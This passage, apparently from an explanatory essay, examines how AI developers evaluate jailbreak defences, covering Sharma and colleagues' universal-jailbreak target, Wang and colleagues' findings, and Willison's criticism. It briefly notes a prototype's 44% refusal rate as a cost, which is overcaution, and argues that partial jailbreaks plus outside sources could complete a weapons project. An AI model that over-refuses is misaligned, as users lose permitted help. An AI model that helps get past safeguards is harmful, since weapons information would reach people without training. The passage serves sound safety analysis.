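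Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues used two of them on a test of graduate-level science, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A person without training couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A broader target would also have drawbacks, as the prototype's 44% refusal rate showed.

The calculation assumes the steps are independent, which is why Sharma and colleagues call it illustrative. Their 60% is the share of questions that one person managed to answer, not the probability of success at each step. An attacker who gets six answers from the model and finds the other four in a library has completed the project, and a trained chemist may need only one answer. Simon Willison, a software developer, made a related criticism when Anthropic announced its results. He was disappointed that the company had asked for a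 single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

The timing gives some support to the suspicion that developers chose a target they could reach. In December 2024, Wang and colleagues reported that no defense they tested could reliably protect even one topic. The next month, Sharma and colleagues, including three of the same authors, presented a defense against universal jailbreaks only and concluded that this problem was "tractable". But Anthropic had already named non-experts' access to weapons information as a central concern in its 2023 safety policy, so it didn't invent that concern to suit the results.

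The harm itself is therefore a good reason for the choice of domain, but a weaker reason for requiring one jailbreak to answer every question. A jailbreak that answers six questions out of eight may be nearly harmless or nearly sufficient, depending on which two answers are missing and how easily the attacker could find them elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing with questions that a real attacker would need answered, and specialists could go further by deciding before the test which combinations of answers would be dangerous.
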